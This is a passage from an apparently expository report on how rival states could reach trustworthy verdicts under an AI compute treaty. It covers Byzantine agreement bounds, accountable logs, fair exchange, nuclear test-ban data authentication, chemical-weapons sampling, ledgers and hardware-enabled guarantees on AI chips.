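The method can convince outsiders only if at most two of the four verifiers lie. Three liars could withhold the statements that justified an honest verifier's change of vote, making the honest verifier look as guilty as the liars.

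Civit, Gilbert and Gramoli (2021), in *Polygraph*, designed a protocol that gives the proof to the participants themselves. It guarantees consensus if fewer than a third of them lie. If more lie and honest participants reach different verdicts, every honest participant eventually obtains proof against at least a third of the group. Civit and colleagues also prove that this guarantee has limits:

- A protocol that reaches consensus whenever fewer than a third lie cannot preserve agreement against more liars, even by giving up on finishing.
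- An honest participant cannot count on having proof against even one liar before it makes the decision that creates the conflict.
- No protocol can promise to convict more than about a third of the group, because that many liars can cause a conflict while the others stay silent.

A government may therefore have acted on a verdict before the proof arrives.

Accountability is less useful with three states. The three can tolerate one liar if messages arrive on time, but if two lie, Sheng and colleagues prove that an outsider can convict at most one. Suppose A and C sign a record that the verdict was "violation" and that B never answered, while B and C sign a record that the verdict was "compliant" and that A never answered. An outside body that later receives both records, each complete and correctly signed, can convict C for signing both. Either A or B must have helped C by deliberately ignoring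 the other's messages, but the outside body can't tell which from the records.

### What a log can and cannot show

Certificates only cover votes, but *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) extends accountability to everything a participant does in a protocol. Each participant logs every message it sends and receives. Each log entry includes a hash, a short fingerprint computed from that entry and the previous hash, so a participant that signs the latest hash commits itself to its whole history. Other participants, serving as witnesses, request the log, run a reference copy of the software on the recorded inputs, and compare the results with the recorded outputs.

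If A keeps one log for B and another for C, B and C can discover this by comparing the fingerprints A has signed, which will not fit into a single log. A participant that sends provably wrong messages is "exposed", and anybody can check the evidence. One that fails to answer is only "suspected", and can clear itself by answering.

Under this arrangement, a hostile witness cannot frame an honest state, because the others will reject an accusation without valid evidence. One honest witness is enough to expose a state that lies. However, the software must always give the same output for the same input, so an AI verifier that chooses its words at random would fail the replay unless its log also recorded the random choices.

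No log can reveal a false report that a participant gives consistently to everyone, so detecting one requires separate evidence. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a heavy gale. If A's verifier reports the same false operation count to every other state, its messages are consistent, and a replay that starts from the false reading reproduces the false count.

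A participant can also defeat the purpose of a protocol without breaking its rules. In a shared storage system that lets members offer any amount of space, a member that offers none has done nothing auditors can punish. Likewise, if the treaty does not say that two linked training runs count as one, a state that splits a run commits no fault that anyone could prove from a log.

Haeberlen and colleagues add that accountability is not enough where a fault does irreversible harm, as when a cash machine pays out money. Accountability works better for deciding whether to repeat an inspection than whether to impose an irreversible penalty.

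### Agreeing that the attempt failed

Three states that have not agreed on signing keys cannot guarantee a broadcast if one of them lies, but they can guarantee that the honest ones agree on whether it worked. Fitzi, Gottesman and colleagues (2002) call this detectable broadcast in *Detectable Byzantine Agreement Secure Against Faulty Majorities*. Either the broadcast succeeds or all honest participants abort, however many others lie. It requires that messages arrive on time and that each participant know who sent them.

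Suppose A, B and C want to replace their signing keys without meeting in person.

1. Each creates a new pair of keys and sends the public key to the other two, who pass on what they received.
2. Each notes "yes" if all the copies of every key match, and "no" otherwise.
3. Each broadcasts its "yes" or "no" by the signed protocol, using the new keys.
4. A participant that receives "yes" from everybody accepts the keys and uses them for real messages. Otherwise, it aborts.

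The honest participants all reach the same decision in the third step, even though it uses keys that the states have not yet agreed on. If at least one honest participant noted "yes", all the honest ones must have sent it matching copies. They therefore hold the same keys, and the signed broadcasts work. If all the honest participants noted "no", the broadcasts may fail, but each honest participant aborts because of its own "no".

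For example, C may falsely tell A that B sent C a different key from the one A received. A records "no" while B records "yes". A and B hold the same keys, so A's "no" reaches B and both abort. They do not learn who was at fault, because A cannot tell whether C misreported B's key or B sent different keys to A and C.

Lamport proved in 1983 that protocols without random choices cannot achieve detectable broadcast if a third or more of the participants may lie. That result does not apply to the protocol above, because its participants generate their keys at random. According to Fitzi and colleagues, the protocol takes f+3 rounds with f liars, or four rounds with one.

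States could use the same method for votes. They would then either hold identical lists of votes or all know they had no list, so B would not call for penalties while C considered the case closed. But a single liar can make every attempt fail. Fitzi and colleagues therefore recommend detectable broadcast when there is another system to fall back on. For a treaty, the fallback could be a meeting where all the delegates exchange keys or votes in one room.

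### Exchanges between two states

Two states can run into trouble even if both want a deal. Suppose A and B each hold chip logs that the other wants to inspect. *Fair Exchange*, by Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner, defines a fair exchange by three requirements. If both sides follow the protocol and the items match their descriptions, each receives what it was promised. For an honest party, the exchange always ends, either in success or in cancellation. If the other side cheats, the honest party loses nothing valuable.

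Two parties cannot guarantee all of this on their own. Messages travel one at a time, so at some point one state, say B, can use A's logs before A can use B's, and B can then stop the exchange. If they exchange the logs page by page, A risks less, but B can still stop while it is a page ahead.

A joint verdict has the same weakness. If A signs first, B can add its signature and hold the complete document before A does. B can then publish or suppress the verdict, whichever suits it better.

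A trusted third party can solve the problem by collecting both items, checking them and passing them on. Pagnia and colleagues explain that the check is necessary because a cheat might send something worthless, such as today's weather forecast. In Asokan, Shoup and Waidner's protocol, two parties exchanging signatures need the third party only if one of them cheats or crashes. However, Chadha, Mitchell and colleagues prove in *Contract Signing, Optimism, and Advantage* (2003) that a signer who relies on the other's good faith in such a protocol gives the other an advantage. While A waits for B's signature, B may be able to decide whether it still wants the deal.

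The third party does not have to read the logs beforehand. A could send B encrypted logs and deposit the key with the third party, which would release it if A failed to deliver. Pagnia and colleagues point out that the key might not work. The third party could then prove that A had cheated, but B would still be unable to read the logs. If the third party checks and encrypts the logs itself, it can always deliver them, but it will have seen A's secrets.

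In a weaker form of fairness, the honest side can only prove to a court that it behaved correctly, and the court then forces the other side to cooperate. To rely on this, rival states would need a court whose orders both obey.

### Does a state behave like a Byzantine fault?

The Byzantine model allows a participant to do anything, even harm itself. But a government usually lies because it expects to gain, and everyone can guess which verdict an accused state wants. A model built on these assumptions might permit agreement in smaller groups.

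*BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) divides participants into three classes, whose initials give the BAR model its name. Byzantine participants may do anything. Altruistic participants follow the protocol even when doing so is against their own interest. Rational participants depart from it only if that increases their own benefit, and the designers must know how to calculate that benefit.

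In their system, at most (n−2)/3 of the n participants may be Byzantine, and all the others may be rational. A group therefore needs at least five members to tolerate one Byzantine participant, and a group of two, three or four can tolerate none.

Selfish participants could profit from silence, which is hard to punish because it leaves what Aiyer and colleagues call a "he said/she said" dispute. Their protocol lets each participant respond without proving anything to a third party, by refusing to serve a partner that fails to send an expected message or by imposing extra work on one that answers late. Under a treaty, B could likewise withhold its chip logs until A resumed sending its own.

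Aiyer and colleagues designed the system for people who store backup copies on one another's computers, such as 500 students in a dormitory. They assume that rational participants value the service too highly to accept any extra risk of its failure, but a state about to be convicted might prefer the whole system to fail. In their model, participants that collude or value harm to others count as Byzantine rather than rational, so an alliance, or a rival that enjoys another's embarrassment, would count as Byzantine.

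### A rule that makes lying unprofitable

*Byzantine Agreement with a Rational Adversary*, by Groce, Katz and colleagues, assumes that one adversary controls all the liars and everyone else is honest. The adversary cares only about which of three outcomes occurs: the honest participants all output one verdict, all output the other, or disagree. If the designers know how the adversary ranks these outcomes, consensus is possible for any number of liars below n, the total number of participants, even without signatures.

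Suppose A wants "compliant" most and "violation" least. Every verifier sends its verdict to all the others. If a verifier receives the same verdict from everybody, it outputs that verdict. Otherwise it outputs "violation". If B and C both found A compliant, A can only hurt itself by sending a different verdict. If either of them found a violation, A cannot prevent the output "violation". The rule would work even with only two verifiers, A and an honest B.

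If the adversary likes disagreement best, the verifiers first exchange their votes using detectable broadcast. If a broadcast fails or the votes differ, they output the verdict the adversary likes least.

Between rivals, B may want a verdict of "violation" as much as A wants "compliant". If they vote that way, a rule that defaults to "violation" lets a dishonest B convict an innocent A, while one that defaults to "compliant" lets a guilty A clear itself. Either default can deter only one side from lying, so the designers would need to know which side might lie.

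They may also know less about the liars' preferences than the theorem requires. Groce and colleagues calculate the limits for partial knowledge when messages arrive on time and participants have no agreed keys.

| What the designers know about the liars | Liars tolerated | Among three | Among five |
|---|---|---|---|
| How they rank all three outcomes | fewer than n | 2 | 4 |
| Only that they like disagreement least | fewer than n/2 | 1 | 2 |
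| Only that they like disagreement most | fewer than n/3 | 0 | 1 |

The bottom row repeats the ordinary bound, which would apply to a state that wants the treaty to fail and does not much care which verdict causes that.

Even if everyone's motives are clear, a punitive default is harsh. If B and C honestly estimate 1.2 and 0.9 × 10^26 operations, A is convicted even though only one estimate puts it over the limit. Groce and colleagues also found that when protocols are combined, a liar that would gain nothing from spoiling a broadcast on its own may spoil it if that changes the final verdict.

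Other assumptions about motives may fit states better. Yamashita and Yasunaga consider a "timid" adversary, which attacks but prefers to escape detection. Governments that deny their violations seem to behave this way. Their broadcast protocol takes five rounds, regardless of how many participants are timid liars. It would not save time in a small treaty, because ordinary signed broadcast is faster with one or two liars.

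Deposits can also change the payoffs. *SNARE* (Ranchal-Pedrosa and Marsh, 2026) deters rational coalitions of up to about 73% of the participants with deposits of less than 0.5% of what the coalition could gain. Setting the deposit requires knowing the value of that gain, and rival states would struggle to put a price on a secret training run.

The main argument for the worst-case model is that it requires no assumptions about motives. Groce and colleagues prove that a protocol that is perfectly secure against arbitrary liars is also secure against rational ones, whatever they want. A protocol that relies on motives can fail if the designers misjudge a government, if a new government has other aims, or if a hacker takes over a verifier. Groups large enough to meet the ordinary bounds therefore have little reason to rely on motives. Two states cannot meet those bounds, so they have to assume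 something about motives. The safest assumption is probably that the accused wants an acquittal, and the treaty can act on it by taking away the accused's vote, without calculating payoffs.

### Excluding accuser and accused

Suppose a treaty has five members and B accuses A. If neither may vote, C, D and E decide, and the usual limits apply only to those three states. *Resilient Byzantine Agreement with Predictions* (2026) restates these limits for messages that arrive on time.

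| Who votes | Liars tolerated with signatures and a reliable deadline | Liars tolerated without signatures or with late messages |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 2 | 1 |
| B, C, D and E | 1 | 1 |
| C, D and E | 1 | 0 |

The smaller panels tolerate fewer liars, but liars without a vote no longer count towards the limit. With signatures and a deadline, a vote of all five has no guarantee if A, B and C lie, but the panel of three still works because only one of its members is lying. If C and D lie, the vote of all five works and the panel has no guarantee. Excluding A and B therefore helps if the parties to a dispute are the most likely to lie, and hurts if the judges are.

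Whether to exclude the accuser, B, as well depends on whether messages arrive on time. If messages are signed and arrive by a deadline, three judges tolerate as many liars as four, so it is better to exclude B, a likely liar. If messages may be late, three judges tolerate no liars but four tolerate one, whether that is B or another judge, so it is better to keep B.

The panel also loses the judgement of A and B, which probably know most about the case because A has the logs and B has whatever made it suspicious. Both can still give evidence without voting. Even without signatures, A can broadcast its logs to three honest judges using the procedure for four participants and one liar, which ensures that the judges all accept the same version even if A sends them different ones.

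With signatures and a deadline, A and B can accept any final verdict that two of the three judges report. The verdict may still be wrong. A and B may also be the two most powerful members and reluctant to obey the other three.

Alliances further reduce the number of impartial judges. If B and C are allies, B can bring the accusation and leave C on the panel. If the treaty also excludes one ally of each party, say C and D, then E decides alone, as an arbitrator, and there is no consensus. In a treaty among four states, excluding only the accuser and the accused leaves two judges, who cannot reach consensus if one may lie. Among three states, the same rule leaves one judge.

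### A neutral with the casting vote

Two rivals, A and B, could add a neutral verifier, N, and adopt the verdict that at least two of the three support. With signed broadcasts and a reliable deadline, this group tolerates one dishonest member, whichever it is. If A and B agree, a dishonest N cannot overrule them, as an arbitrator could. But A and B are likely to disagree in every serious dispute, and N's vote then decides the verdict.

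If messages may arrive late, A and B must either trust the neutral N never to lie or find at least four neutrals if one of them may lie.

What the rivals must trust N to do depends on its job.

| N's job | What A and B must trust N to do | Evidence if N fails |
|---|---|---|
| Hold encrypted logs or keys for an exchange | keep them secret and release them when due | a signed receipt can show what N held, but a leak may leave no trace |
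| Pass on both states' signed statements | give A and B the same list | two different lists with N's signature |
| Cast the deciding vote | judge the evidence competently and without favour | none, if N gives both states the same wrong verdict |

Rivals can therefore check a neutral more easily when it handles messages than when it judges evidence. N also needs its own sources if it has a casting vote. If it relies on logs from A, its vote adds little to A's.

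N must also be able to vote. The treaty needs a default for when A and B disagree and N does not answer. A default of "compliant" gives A a reason to keep N's inspectors out or dispute N's appointment, while a default of "violation" gives B a reason to obstruct N. Naming a substitute for N in advance would reduce this incentive, as long as the same state could not obstruct both.

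## How did nuclear arms control let rivals trust one instrument?

Rivals that cannot find a neutral state can try to build an instrument that both of them trust. Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, began work on one in the early 1970s for a proposed ban on all nuclear tests. The plan was to put seismic sensors in boreholes on Soviet territory to detect underground explosions. Simmons describes how the design developed in *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes* (1988). The host is the state with the sensor on its territory, and the monitor is the state that receives the data.

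Each side presumed the other would cheat if it could. The monitor feared the host would replace the record of an explosion with one from a quiet day. The host feared the monitor's equipment would send out more than the agreed seismic data. Encrypting everything would have protected the monitor, but the Soviets would not have accepted messages they could not read. Simmons believes this was the first application to require authentication without secrecy.

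### Three designs for one borehole

In the 1972 design, the equipment sent its readings unencrypted and added a short code, which it computed from the whole message with a secret key. The host could read the data at once but could check the code only later, when the monitor handed over the key. If the key reproduced the code, the host could be confident that the code had not concealed a message, because hiding one would have required the monitor to find a key that turned those readings into the code it wanted. To forge readings, the host would have had to solve the same hard problem by working out the key from earlier messages, so each side relied on the other being unable to solve it.

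The host still had to trust the monitor until the key arrived. The designers could shorten the wait by using a new key for each short block of data and releasing it after about one satellite round trip to the monitor.

Public-key signatures removed the wait. The device in the borehole would hold a signing key that only the United States knew, and would erase it if anyone tampered with the package. Each signed message would include the station number, date, time and message number. The Soviets would have the public key, and could hold each message until they had checked that it contained nothing else.

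However, the monitor also knew the signing key, so it could forge the record of an explosion. The United States could still act alone on a genuine record, for example by resuming its own tests, as it did in 1962 after the Soviets broke a joint moratorium. But if it wanted to convince the United Nations or NATO, the Soviets could dismiss the record as an American forgery, and the Americans could not prove otherwise.

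The third design chains three signing devices, one each from the host, the monitor and an arbiter. The first device signs the data, and each of the others signs the output of the one before it. Each party builds its own device, keeps its signing key private and gives everybody the public key. Sandia had considered a single key to which all three parties would contribute, but they could not easily trust the equipment for it.

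| Design | When the host can check that nothing is hidden | Who could forge a reading | Could it convince a third party? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret key, released later | after the key arrives | the monitor, and later the host | no |
| Monitor's signing key | at once | the monitor | no |
| Chain of three signing keys | at once | only all three parties together | yes |

With the chain, the host cannot disown an incriminating record by publishing its own key, because the other two keys are still secret. If the host and the arbiter collude, the monitor can still use its own signature to tell which records are genuine. If they also publish their keys, the monitor may be unable to prove to outsiders which records are genuine, but under the second design it could never prove this.

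The chain also prevents equivocation. Every message has a number, so nobody can show two capitals different readings for the same number without all three keys. But any of the three parties can end the record by switching off its device. The host must also check which signature scheme the others use, because Simmons discovered that some schemes let a signer hide a message in the signature.

*How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* describes the chain of signatures, developed over nearly two decades, as a complete technical solution. That is true only under the paper's assumption that the parties can deceive one another only by manipulating the data. A signature cannot show that somebody has shielded the sensor from the surrounding rock.

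### Two tests for one device

Seismic readings contain nothing that the host needs to hide, but measurements of a nuclear warhead can reveal its design. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, explain that a device for this purpose must pass two tests:

- Certification satisfies the host that the device will not reveal secrets about the weapon or the building.
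- Authentication satisfies the monitor that the device reports the true state of the object.

Tolk (2015), in *Authentication in Arms Control*, divides authentication into two parts. The monitor must know that the equipment works accurately, and that the data came from that equipment at the right time and have not been changed since. Signatures help the monitor authenticate the data but not the equipment.

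The usual way to protect the host is an information barrier, a combination of hardware, software and procedures that surrounds the detector and releases only an agreed answer. It might show a green light if the object contains more than a certain amount of plutonium. But the barrier also hides the readings the monitor would need to check the light, so a dishonest host could build a device that always shows green.

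Each side also wants to be the last to examine the device in private. A host that has it last could alter the result, and a monitor that has it last could add a hidden transmitter. MacArthur and colleagues propose a procedure that avoids this conflict.

1. Both sides design the device together and allow no component that either of them does not fully understand.
2. The host certifies several identical copies.
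3. The monitor picks one copy at random for the inspection and takes at least one other home to examine as it likes. Any spare copies stay under joint seal.
4. The two sides test the chosen copy together at the host's site and then use it.

The host has certified whichever copy the monitor picks, and the monitor knows that the host could not predict the choice. Suppose there are ten copies, the host has rigged three, and the monitor takes two home. The host succeeds if the copy in use is rigged and the two at home are not, which has a probability of 3/10 × 7/9 × 6/8, or 17.5%. Rigging more or fewer copies would lower that probability. If the monitor takes four home, the host's best chance falls to about 11%.

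These figures assume that the monitor always recognises a rigged copy and that nobody exchanges copies after the choice. Guarding the copies can be cumbersome and expensive, and MacArthur and colleagues admit that the practical side of random selection is not well understood. Joint testing is also difficult because it would take several kilograms of weapons material with known properties, and the host would probably know which test object was in the device. An electronic pulse generator could test everything in the device except the detectors.

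MacArthur and colleagues exclude the case in which one side is not committed to the agreement, even though Byzantine protocols exist for that case. Their slides also rule out secret keys in either side's components. Simmons's chain could not meet that condition because each party must keep its signing key hidden from the others.

*Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data Through the use of Secret and Public Cryptographic Keys* (Benz, Tolk and Tanner, 2014) describes one way to combine signatures with secrecy. A device called the "Red Box" checks that data come from genuine sensors, signs them and passes them to the host. The host can remove sensitive parts before forwarding the rest, and the monitor can still check that what it receives is authentic. The treaty would have to specify what the host may remove, because otherwise the host could remove the evidence of a violation.

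Norway, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States tested inspector-supplied equipment in June 2022 at Y-12, an American nuclear weapons plant. Brotz, Connolly and colleagues explain in *2022 Data Authentication Demonstration* that one of the other three countries provided the monitoring device, and the plant had to certify it. This was an easier test than rivals would face, because the four states are partners and the Americans were certifying a design from Sandia, an American laboratory.

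### An instrument that inspectors may open

In the final summary report on Sandia's COGNIZANT project, Marleau (2025) writes that information barriers are designed for the host's needs and leave the monitor to work out whether the equipment is genuine. Marleau describes two instruments that never contain secret information, so the host might let inspectors examine them completely.

Each instrument has one radiation detector inside a rotating mask, with a warhead on either side. Wherever one half of the mask has an opening, the opposite half is solid. If the two warheads are identical, the mask lets through from one exactly the radiation it blocks from the other, so the detector's count stays constant as the mask turns, apart from random noise. If the warheads differ, the count rises and falls.

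Marleau also describes how an inspection could work. The inspectors open the instrument and test it with a trusted neutron source at a distance they choose. The host then positions the two warheads and the mask. The inspectors start the counter and see only whether the total lies between two agreed limits. They repeat this for several mask positions.

In laboratory trials, moving radiation sources replaced the warheads. The two sources in each pair traced either identical rings or rings whose radii differed by two centimetres, and the instruments distinguished matching from non-matching pairs about as often as computer models had predicted.

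The instruments show only that two objects are the same. Two identical fakes would pass, so inspectors must already know that one of the objects is a real warhead. Long or repeated measurements might also reveal design details through small fluctuations in the count, which is a reason to keep the totals hidden.

### Shared data and separate judgments

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has not entered into force, but its worldwide monitoring network is already operating. Stations in many countries send data to the International Data Centre in Vienna, which shares it with the member states.

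Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) describes how the data are protected. A security device at each station creates the signing keys, and the public keys go to a certificate authority through the treaty organisation's secretariat. Both the Vienna centre and the national data centres check the signatures, so a government can confirm that the data are genuine without relying on the Vienna centre. If a signature fails, the Vienna centre does not use the data to detect events. Remote commands to a station also need authentication, since an intruder could otherwise interfere with its operation.

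Two further measures deal with tampering that happens before the data are signed. The equipment sits in a locked vault, cabinet or building, and the centre monitors an intrusion switch there. Analysts also look for sudden changes in a station's background readings and compare its signals with those from the rest of the network. If a host shielded one sensor but stations in other countries recorded a tremor, the host would have to explain the discrepancy.

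Public-key signatures are especially important in a treaty with many members. If all members checked the data with one shared secret key, any of them could forge it. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (1996) therefore recommends public keys for multilateral monitoring. Mukhortova compares shared-key codes with public-key signatures for readings that inspectors collect on site, and notes that a signature, unlike a shared-key code, also prevents the sender from denying that it sent a message.

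The network gives all member states the same evidence. The Vienna centre analyses the signals and lists events, but the treaty's protocol leaves the final judgment on what an event was to each state. The analysis is also a joint effort. Staff of the centre from the United States, Russia, France, Greece and the Philippines wrote most of a chapter on the network by Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues (2012).

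In distributed computing terms, the network handles broadcast and leaves consensus to governments. The stations can keep working even when governments disagree about an event. Governments need a common decision only for an on-site inspection, which requires at least 30 votes from the treaty's 51-member Executive Council. If 22 members vote against or abstain, there is no inspection, even if the data are validly signed.

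### One sample, two laboratories

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets more than one party analyse the same evidence. Under its Verification Annex, inspectors analyse samples on site where possible. If they send samples away, at least two laboratories designated by the organisation that runs the convention must analyse them. The organisation's director-general certifies the laboratories and chooses which ones to use for each case. The inspected state may keep part of every sample to run its own analysis.

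This arrangement guards against mistakes as well as lies. If the organisation accepts only results on which two laboratories agree, no laboratory can establish a violation alone. But one laboratory can prevent a finding by reporting a different result, and a third would then have to break the tie. The laboratories also depend on the same sample. If somebody contaminated it before the inspectors divided it, all the laboratories could identify the contaminant correctly and reach the wrong conclusion, so the inspectors have to seal and track every portion.

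A dispute in 2018 showed how little such agreement may settle. After a nerve-agent attack in the English city of Salisbury, designated laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical. Russia's foreign minister then said that a Swiss laboratory had found traces of another substance, BZ. The director-general replied that a chemical used to make BZ had been in a control sample the organisation had prepared to check the laboratories' work. The laboratories had identified the nerve agent but not who had used it, which Britain and Russia continued to dispute.

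Under the chemical convention, a member can also request a "challenge inspection" of another member. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member Executive Council, or 31 members, vote within 12 hours to stop it. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in that decision. A council member that doesn't vote therefore helps the inspection proceed, whereas under the test-ban treaty it would help block one. The rule's effect in a real dispute is unknown, because no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

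### Would a shared ledger help?

A shared ledger, or blockchain, is a record copied on every participant's machine, or node. The nodes use a consensus protocol to agree on which new entries to accept. Fingerprints link the blocks of entries, as in the PeerReview logs, so nobody can change an old entry unnoticed.

*The trust machine* (Burford, 2020), a King's College London report, proposes using such a ledger to verify nuclear disarmament. Each participating country would run one or more nodes, and only approved inspectors and devices could add data. A state could, for example, record an encrypted declaration of its warheads at the start of negotiations and reveal the contents in stages, and the others could check that it had not changed the declaration. Two states could do this without a ledger by exchanging signed fingerprints of their declarations, but a ledger would let other countries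 hold the same record.

Burford's report compares adding a ledger entry to launching a missile with two keys, except that there might be 500 or 1,000 keys and a "critical mass" would have to turn together. It leaves the choice of protocol to specialists and does not specify how many dishonest countries the ledger should tolerate. *Exploring Distributed Ledger Technology for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation* (Persi Paoli and Vestergaard, 2021), a paper for the UN's disarmament research institute, explains that this threshold varies by algorithm.

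The bounds apply to the number of governments, not the number of nodes, so a ledger with nodes only in the United States and Russia could not tolerate a single liar. Burford suggests that countries without nuclear weapons could check the integrity of encrypted data without being able to read them. Four such countries, if independent of one another and of both rivals, could run the protocol and tolerate one liar among themselves.

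Burford also writes that secretly changing data would require hacking every node at once. This applies to old entries that honest nodes already hold. New entries are easier to attack, since if two of the four governments lie, they can get conflicting entries accepted when messages arrive late.

Persi Paoli and Vestergaard point out that an attacker cannot take over a ledger with approved members by buying computing power, as can happen with public cryptocurrencies. But approved governments can still collude. Persi Paoli and Vestergaard see the main risks in how an authority vets participants and controls their access. Somebody has to decide who may run a node, which conflicts with Burford's argument that a ledger removes the need for a central authority. Burford acknowledges that states would need new ways to decide who writes the software, checks it and corrects its faults. Rivals would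 have to agree on these matters and on who may run a node before the ledger could help them.

Hyperledger Fabric, an existing system, lets its designers specify which members must approve each kind of entry. A treaty could use such a rule to require approval from both rivals and a neutral party, rather than from a set number of nodes.

The prototypes so far deal with a simpler problem, keeping accounts of civilian nuclear material.

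- In Finland, the nuclear regulator, the Stimson Center and the University of New South Wales launched SLAFKA in 2020. Companies record transfers of material directly with one another, while the regulator observes.
- In Australia, researchers at the University of New South Wales built SLUMBAT, which could also account for shipments in transit.
- In the United States, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory built a ledger to match reports of shipments with reports of their arrival. The International Atomic Energy Agency's software matches 95% of domestic reports but only 25% of those on foreign transfers, and staff have to match the rest by hand.

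These projects show that a ledger can improve bookkeeping between companies and regulators, but they do not test whether hostile governments could use one to settle a disputed entry.

Another concern is that the pattern of transactions may reveal sensitive information even when the entries are encrypted, as the SLUMBAT researchers warned. Burford quotes experts from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, who caution that using a blockchain does not by itself solve security problems.

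A ledger also cannot show whether an entry is true. Persi Paoli and Vestergaard note that poorly attached serial numbers could make the whole system unreliable even if the ledger worked perfectly, so inspectors would still have to examine the objects. Burford answers that ledgers were never meant to guarantee accurate declarations, and that a state that attacked one would in effect announce that it was abandoning the agreement. But a state could cheat quietly, without attacking the ledger, by signing a false declaration and entering it according to the rules.

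## Do the proposed AI verification schemes meet the bounds?

The proposed AI verification schemes would check declarations against evidence from the chips that do the computing. Whether rival states could rely on the resulting verdicts depends on who controls each component, what one dishonest state can corrupt, and what happens when verdicts conflict.

### A trusted third party in every chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes building a trusted third party into the hardware, because the major powers would struggle to find or create an inspection body that they all trusted. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second chip, the "guarantee processor", which handles all data and instructions going in and out. The guarantee processor could sign a claim such as "this model took fewer than 10^26 operations" without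 revealing the exact number. If anybody broke into the enclosure, the device would erase its signing key.

In the running example, B, C and D would check signatures from A's chips instead of estimating A's operations from electricity readings, and would all get the same answer. If the chips never signed a false report, one such neutral participant would be enough for any number of rivals. But a million guarantee processors of one design count as a single participant, because whoever designs or manufactures them could corrupt them all.

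In the companion report *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider who should design the devices. Adapting existing security chips would be quick, but manufacturers built those chips to withstand commercial threats, and a subtle weakness could survive later inspection. States could instead design a new device together and make each other justify every choice.

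Two blocs that cannot work together could each design and make a guarantee processor to the same specification. Every output would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if they disagreed. A dishonest bloc could not make the device sign a false claim, because the other bloc's processor would give a different output. However, it could hide a trigger that made its own processor fail on command, which would shut down the other bloc's chips too. A verdict that every state must sign has the same weakness. If three blocs each supplied a processor, two working processors could outvote a faulty one. In either version, everybody must trust the part that compares the outputs. Aarne and Petrie suggest protecting it with nested enclosures, each made by a different bloc.

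Somebody must also check that factories follow the design. Aarne and Petrie would station a representative of each major bloc in the factory and closely examine about one finished device in a thousand. If A slipped in 1,000 rigged devices, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one. The chance would be 95% for 3,000 rigged devices and 0.1% for a single one. Aarne and Petrie note that one compromised device may be enough to steal a powerful model. Breaking a cap on large training runs would take many more, so the sampling protects the cap better than secrets.

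Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of the scheme is feasible but expect early versions to compromise on security. The devices also provide no information about chips without them. Aarne and Petrie therefore want a registry of chips and factories, and expect national intelligence agencies to search for secret stockpiles.

### How many states must approve a rule?

The guarantee processor could also enforce rules, for example by refusing to continue a training run that exceeds the cap. Petrie and colleagues leave open who would set these rules, from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. Aarne and Petrie describe a basic arrangement:

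1. A few "approvers", probably major states or blocs, have their public keys built into every device.
2. A new version of the rules needs all their signatures.
3. Each version expires after a set time, such as three months. A device without a valid version locks.
4. If the approvers cannot agree on new rules, some of them, such as a majority, can extend the old ones.

As long as one approver is honest, the others cannot put two conflicting sets of new rules into force. But any approver can veto a change, and without the fourth step, a single refusal would eventually lock every device. Aarne and Petrie warn that if a state had secretly learned to bypass the restrictions on its own chips, it could use such a refusal to disable everyone else's.

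The fourth step makes equivocation possible. Suppose all the approvers sign a stricter cap, and A then secretly signs an extension of the old one for its own data centres. If a single signature is enough for an extension, A's chips will keep applying the old cap and cannot detect that a new one exists.

The reasoning about quorums implies that an extension should need more than f signatures when up to f of the n approvers may be dishonest, so that at least one honest approver must sign. An honest approver will not extend the old rules after signing new ones. The extension should need at most n−f signatures, or the dishonest approvers could block every extension by refusing to sign. Both conditions can hold only if n is at least 2f+1.

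| Approvers | Signatures needed to extend | Can one dishonest approver extend the old rules secretly? | Can it block every extension? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | yes | no |
| 2 | 2 | no | yes |
| 3 | 2 | no | no |
| 4 | 2 or 3 | no | no |

Three approvers are enough to tolerate one liar, even when messages may be late, because new rules need everybody's signature. However, if the approvers sign an extension and agree on new rules a week later, both the old and new rules are usable until the extension expires. Two approvers can never have both protections, so the arrangement does not suit a treaty between the United States and China alone.

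States could remove the individual veto by letting, say, three of four approvers change the rules. The usual minimum of 3f+1 then applies if messages may be late. Aarne and Petrie doubt that major states would accept this, because the other states could pass a rule that slowed a type of chip or model that only one state used.

They also suggest addressing double signing by keeping each approver's key in a guarantee processor that numbers every signature. This resembles the trusted counters that lower the bound in theory. But it relies on the same hardware as the chips, so one flaw could defeat both.

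### Six layers, but how many controllers?

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six "largely independent" layers that together draw on several kinds of evidence. Each layer could verify compliance on its own if fully built.

| Layer | Evidence | Who might corrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | signed records of what the chips computed | the chips' makers, or the inspected state |
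| Network taps | copies of data passing between chips | the taps' makers, or the inspected state |
| Analogue sensors | power use and other physical readings | the sensors' makers, or the inspected state |
| Whistleblower programmes | reports from staff | the inspected state, by threatening staff |
| Interviews | answers from staff | the inspected state, by coaching staff |
| National intelligence | intercepted messages, human sources and hacking | the state that collects it |

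The inspected state thus has some way to interfere with at least five of the six layers. The layers are still useful together, because rigging a chip and silencing an engineer take different skills. Baker and colleagues also argue that the layers protect one another. To tamper with chips, for example, a state needs people who might reveal it. OpenAI listed 85 core contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 712 for Gemini. Baker and colleagues warn that this protection could weaken as AI systems take over more of the work.

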